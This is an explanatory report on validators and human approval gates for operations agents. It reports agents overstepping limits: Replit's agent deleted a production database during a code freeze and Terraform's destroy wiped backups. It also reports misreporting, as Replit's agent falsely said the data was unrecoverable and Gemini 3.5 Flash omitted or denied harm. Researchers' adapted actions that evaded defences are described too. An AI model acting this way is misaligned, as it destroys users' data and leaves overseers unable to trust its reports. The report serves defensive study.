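Most organisations limit their production agents to a few supervised tasks. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed practitioners about 86 deployed systems between April and November 2025. In the survey, 68% of agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% took fewer than five. Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams had fixed the agent's workflow in advance.

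Two of the 20 interviewed teams used agents for operations work in ways that resemble New Relic's product. One team's agent could only read production systems, and it wrote bug reports for engineers. The other team's agent recommended actions, which engineers carried out. Only one of the 20 teams let its agent explore freely, in a sandbox where automated checks tested its changes before they reached production.

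Pan and colleagues conclude that teams deliberately give up capability for reliability. Their sample over-represents their own professional contacts, and agents have become far more capable since 2025, so the numbers have probably changed. Microsoft and AWS, for instance, now offer agents that can make changes. A limit on steps is a weak safety measure by itself, because an agent can delete a database in one step.

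Two-thirds of the surveyed systems allowed response times of minutes or longer, so they could wait for a person. A repair agent has less time during an outage.

### How well people check

All five products can require a person to approve a proposed change before it is made, and AWS's agent makes no change without that approval. How much this protects the system depends on how carefully the person reads the proposal.

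Tests of repair agents have mostly replaced the human approver with a script. ARBITER's script approved every plan that passed the validator. The simulated user in Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, approved only actions requested in the task, and agents built on five models caused no harm in 135 sessions with it. A real engineer will be somewhere between the two in strictness, but neither test measured where.

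Even with an ideal approver, one model, GPT-5.6-luna, finished its task in 7 of 27 sessions with confirmation (26%), compared with 94 of 234 with no defence (40%). The two sets of sessions covered different mixes of tasks, so confirmation may not account for the whole difference.

Direct evidence of approval fatigue among engineers is scarce, but medicine has a comparable problem. In *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2006), van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed studies of prescribing software and found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of its safety warnings. Many overrides were justified because the warning did not matter for that patient.

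A good planner could make approvers' fatigue worse. If an engineer reviews ten plans a day and one in 200 is harmful, the engineer sees a harmful plan only about once every 20 days. *Tips for Leaders on Delegating Security Work to AI Agents* advises managers to expect approvers to trust an agent too readily, and to have someone recheck a sample of what they approve.

One argument for letting low-risk repairs run unattended is that engineers can review the remaining plans more carefully. If eight of the ten daily plans add one replica to a service with a fixed maximum, the gate can handle those eight and the engineer has only two to review. Unattended repairs also start immediately. Kubernaut's approval requests expire after 15 minutes by default, so a repair does not happen if nobody answers at night.

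The same tips recommend setting autonomy separately for each kind of action, with more for actions that are easy to reverse. Elastic, which sells tools for building such agents, likewise suggests granting automation autonomy one class of incident at a time, based on its track record. Even low-risk actions can cause harm, so unattended actions still need a limit over time and a check on whether users are better off.

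Kubernaut's documentation recommends moving to automatic repairs gradually. A team begins with a dry run, in which the system investigates and chooses workflows but executes nothing. The team then approves production repairs by hand for some weeks, and finally lets trusted workflows run without approval. The documentation suggests several approvals without a rejection as one sign that a workflow is ready. That is poor evidence if the approvers have stopped reading, because they would then approve any workflow. Kubernaut's scores for whether each repair worked are a better guide.

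### Agents that deleted live data

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted the production database of SaaStr, a community for software founders. SaaStr's founder, Jason Lemkin, had declared a code freeze and had told the agent many times to change nothing without permission. Lemkin wrote that the agent then told him the data could not be restored, which turned out to be false. Replit's chief executive confirmed the deletion and announced that the company would separate development and production databases.

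Separating the development and production databases would have prevented the incident. The agent's development work used the same database as the live site, so it held credentials for data it had no need to change. A filter for dangerous commands might not have stopped the agent. When Wang and colleagues rebuilt the incident, the agent could wipe the production records just by running the project's tests, because the test setup recreated a table in the shared database.

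In the DataTalks.Club case, Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with Terraform, a tool that creates and removes cloud resources and keeps a file listing the ones it manages. The agent ran a more obvious command, Terraform's "destroy", with an old copy of that file, which listed the production systems. Grigorev later wrote that the command also deleted the automatic backups, and that AWS recovered the data about a day later.

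A fixed list of allowed actions that left out "destroy" would have blocked this command, and so would the rule against deletions in AWS's agent. Requiring approval might not have helped, because Grigorev wanted some duplicate resources removed and a request to destroy resources could have looked reasonable to him. He would have needed to see which resources the command would remove.

In another incident, a user told a personal assistant built on the agent software OpenClaw to suggest which emails to delete, but not to delete them. The assistant shortened its record of the conversation to save space, lost that instruction, and deleted more than 200 emails. A rule in a validator cannot disappear this way, because it is not part of the text that the model reads and rewrites.

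None of these agents was repairing a Kubernetes cluster. Wang and colleagues found 199 agent incidents suitable for rebuilding, and only two came from cloud operations. The cases show how agents with live credentials fail, but they are weak evidence about repair agents.

### Rebuilding the incidents

A news report can name a cause without showing that it was the cause. Wang and colleagues built ROGUE-AI, a system that turns a report into an experiment. It recreates the situation offline with invented data, alongside a control that lacks only the hazard the report blames. In the Replit case the tests use the production database in one version and a temporary database in the other. Code inspects the final state and decides whether harm occurred. The estimated effect of the hazard is

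effect = harm rate with the hazard − harm rate without it

Researchers built 108 replications from 96 incidents and ran each version three times with each of five models. Agents repeated the reported mistake in 18% to 33% of runs, depending on the model. The rate in the controls was at most 1%, so the hazard accounted for nearly all of the harm.

Wang and colleagues' headline figure is that ROGUE-AI reproduced the harm in 89% of its 108 replications, but the five models reproduced only 57 (53%) in the main runs. The other 39 successful replications needed an older or weaker model, more turns or a missing detail of the product. Models are also improving. Claude Sonnet 5.5, which could run 63 of the replications, caused harm in 12% of runs, while the original five caused harm in 15% to 35% on the same set. Wang and colleagues did not test the strongest models now available.

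The agent program also matters. Wang and colleagues ran ten replications of destructive actions in two real products, Codex CLI and Claude Code. Nine of the ten, including the Replit and Terraform deletions, caused no harm in three runs with each product. In the Replit case, both products asked for permission.

The tenth incident went wrong every time. An agent had originally copied a user's photos and then deleted the originals, but some of the files were placeholders for photos stored online. The placeholders passed the user's check that the copy was complete, so the agents went ahead with the deletion. The deletion was admissible but harmful, and the check did not catch this because it tested the wrong thing.

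About half of the replications also ran with defences, most of which the original reports or the vendors had proposed. The researchers then wrote new versions of some attacks and hazards to get around each defence. The table adds up the results for the five models.

| Defence | Harmful runs | Harmful runs after adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions or labels for the model | 26 of 198 (13%) | 6 of 15 (40%) |
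| Checks on tool calls, such as allow-lists and caps | 26 of 730 (4%) | 98 of 352 (28%) |
| Tracking where data came from | 0 of 141 | 3 of 62 (5%) |
| Confirmation by the simulated user | 0 of 135 | Not tested |

The checks on tool calls are the nearest thing here to a validator. They let little harm through at first, but far more once the researchers changed the form of an action while keeping its effect. One defence blocked a list of paths, and the adapted action put the data at a path that was not listed. ARBITER's closed list should be harder to get around because it rejects anything not on it. Different incidents tested different defences, so the rows can't be used to rank them.

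Of the 72 incidents that caused harm outside research, 62 involved no attacker, and only two were prompt injection. The most common causes were a wrong target (23 incidents) and unlimited authority (21). Prompt injection still matters for a gate's design, but these incidents suggest that operators face more risk from agents trying to do their assigned work.

Wang and colleagues also tested what makes an agent notice a hazard. On replications where harm was very frequent, they added a note after each tool result that named the hazard and its consequence, such as that running the tests would drop the production database. Harm fell to one of 40 runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and to at most 62% of runs with the other models. Repeating the rule left harm at 67% to 80%. A gate could add such notes from its own data, such as a warning that a CPU change will replace all 40 pods. It would still need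 to refuse dangerous changes, because some models went ahead despite the warning.

### Two outages without language models

Deterministic validators can fail too. On 4 October 2021, Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp went offline for about six hours. Meta's report, *More details about the October 4 outage*, traces this to a command issued during routine maintenance. The command was meant to measure spare capacity on the network that joins Meta's data centres, but it disconnected them all. Meta's tool for auditing such commands should have stopped it, but a bug let it through.

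Another automatic rule then made the outage worse. Meta's DNS servers, which tell other computers where to find its services, withdraw from the internet when they cannot reach a data centre. That is sensible when one location has a bad connection, but this time every location lost its connection, so all the servers withdrew. Engineers had also lost many of their internal tools and had to go to the data centres in person.

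A validator with such a bug gives the same wrong answer every time, and operators may not find out until a dangerous request arrives. They can guard against this by sending the validator a request it must refuse, as Toyoda and colleagues did before each run. A second check at the API server also helps if it does not share the faulty code.

The AWS outage of October 2025 came from a check whose result was out of date. AWS's summary of the event describes automation that updates the network addresses of its database service, DynamoDB. One program writes numbered plans, and three copies of another, called Enactors, apply them independently so that updates continue if one fails. Before applying a plan, an Enactor checks that the plan is newer than the one in use.

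On 19 October, the sequence in AWS's Northern Virginia region was as follows:

1. One Enactor checked its plan, which was then new enough, and became unusually slow.
2. Another Enactor applied a much newer plan and began to delete old ones.
3. The slow Enactor, relying on its earlier check, replaced the newer plan with its old one.
4. The clean-up deleted that old plan, although it was now in use.

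This removed every address for DynamoDB in the region and left the automation unable to repair the record, so engineers had to fix it by hand. DynamoDB was unreachable for almost three hours, and services that depended on it had problems for much longer.

The age check was correct when the Enactor made it. Repeating it in the same step as the write, as Kubernetes' conditional updates allow, would have stopped the old plan from replacing the new one. The clean-up needed a separate check that the plan it was about to delete was not in use.

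### What incident reports leave out

People write incident reports when something goes wrong, so the reports contain almost nothing about harm that a validator prevented. If a validator blocks an agent from deleting a namespace, the service keeps running and nobody writes about it. False blocks are nearly as hard to find in reports. If a validator blocked the right repair and an outage lasted 20 minutes longer as a result, it would probably appear only as a long outage.

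Incident reports also do not give the number of incidents per agent action. Wang and colleagues counted 63 suitable incidents in 2025 and 136 in the first ten months of 2026. Agents may have become more dangerous, or people may have used many more of them. The counts do not show which, because nobody knows how many actions agents took in either year. The missing totals also prevent a comparison between products with and without gates.

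The details in incident reports are often unreliable as well. Wang and colleagues had to correct 76 of the 253 reports they collected. According to one headline, an agent deleted a finished season of a Swedish television series, but the broadcaster investigated and blamed human error. An agent's own account is not a reliable alternative. In the replications, Gemini 3.5 Flash's final message omitted or denied the harm in 77 of 136 harmful runs.

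Operators could use their gates' records to supply much of the missing data. Kubernaut keeps an audit trail and ARBITER stores every plan, so their users could publish how many repairs an agent proposed, how many the gate refused and how the service fared afterwards. Someone would still have to judge which refusals prevented harm and which blocked safe repairs.
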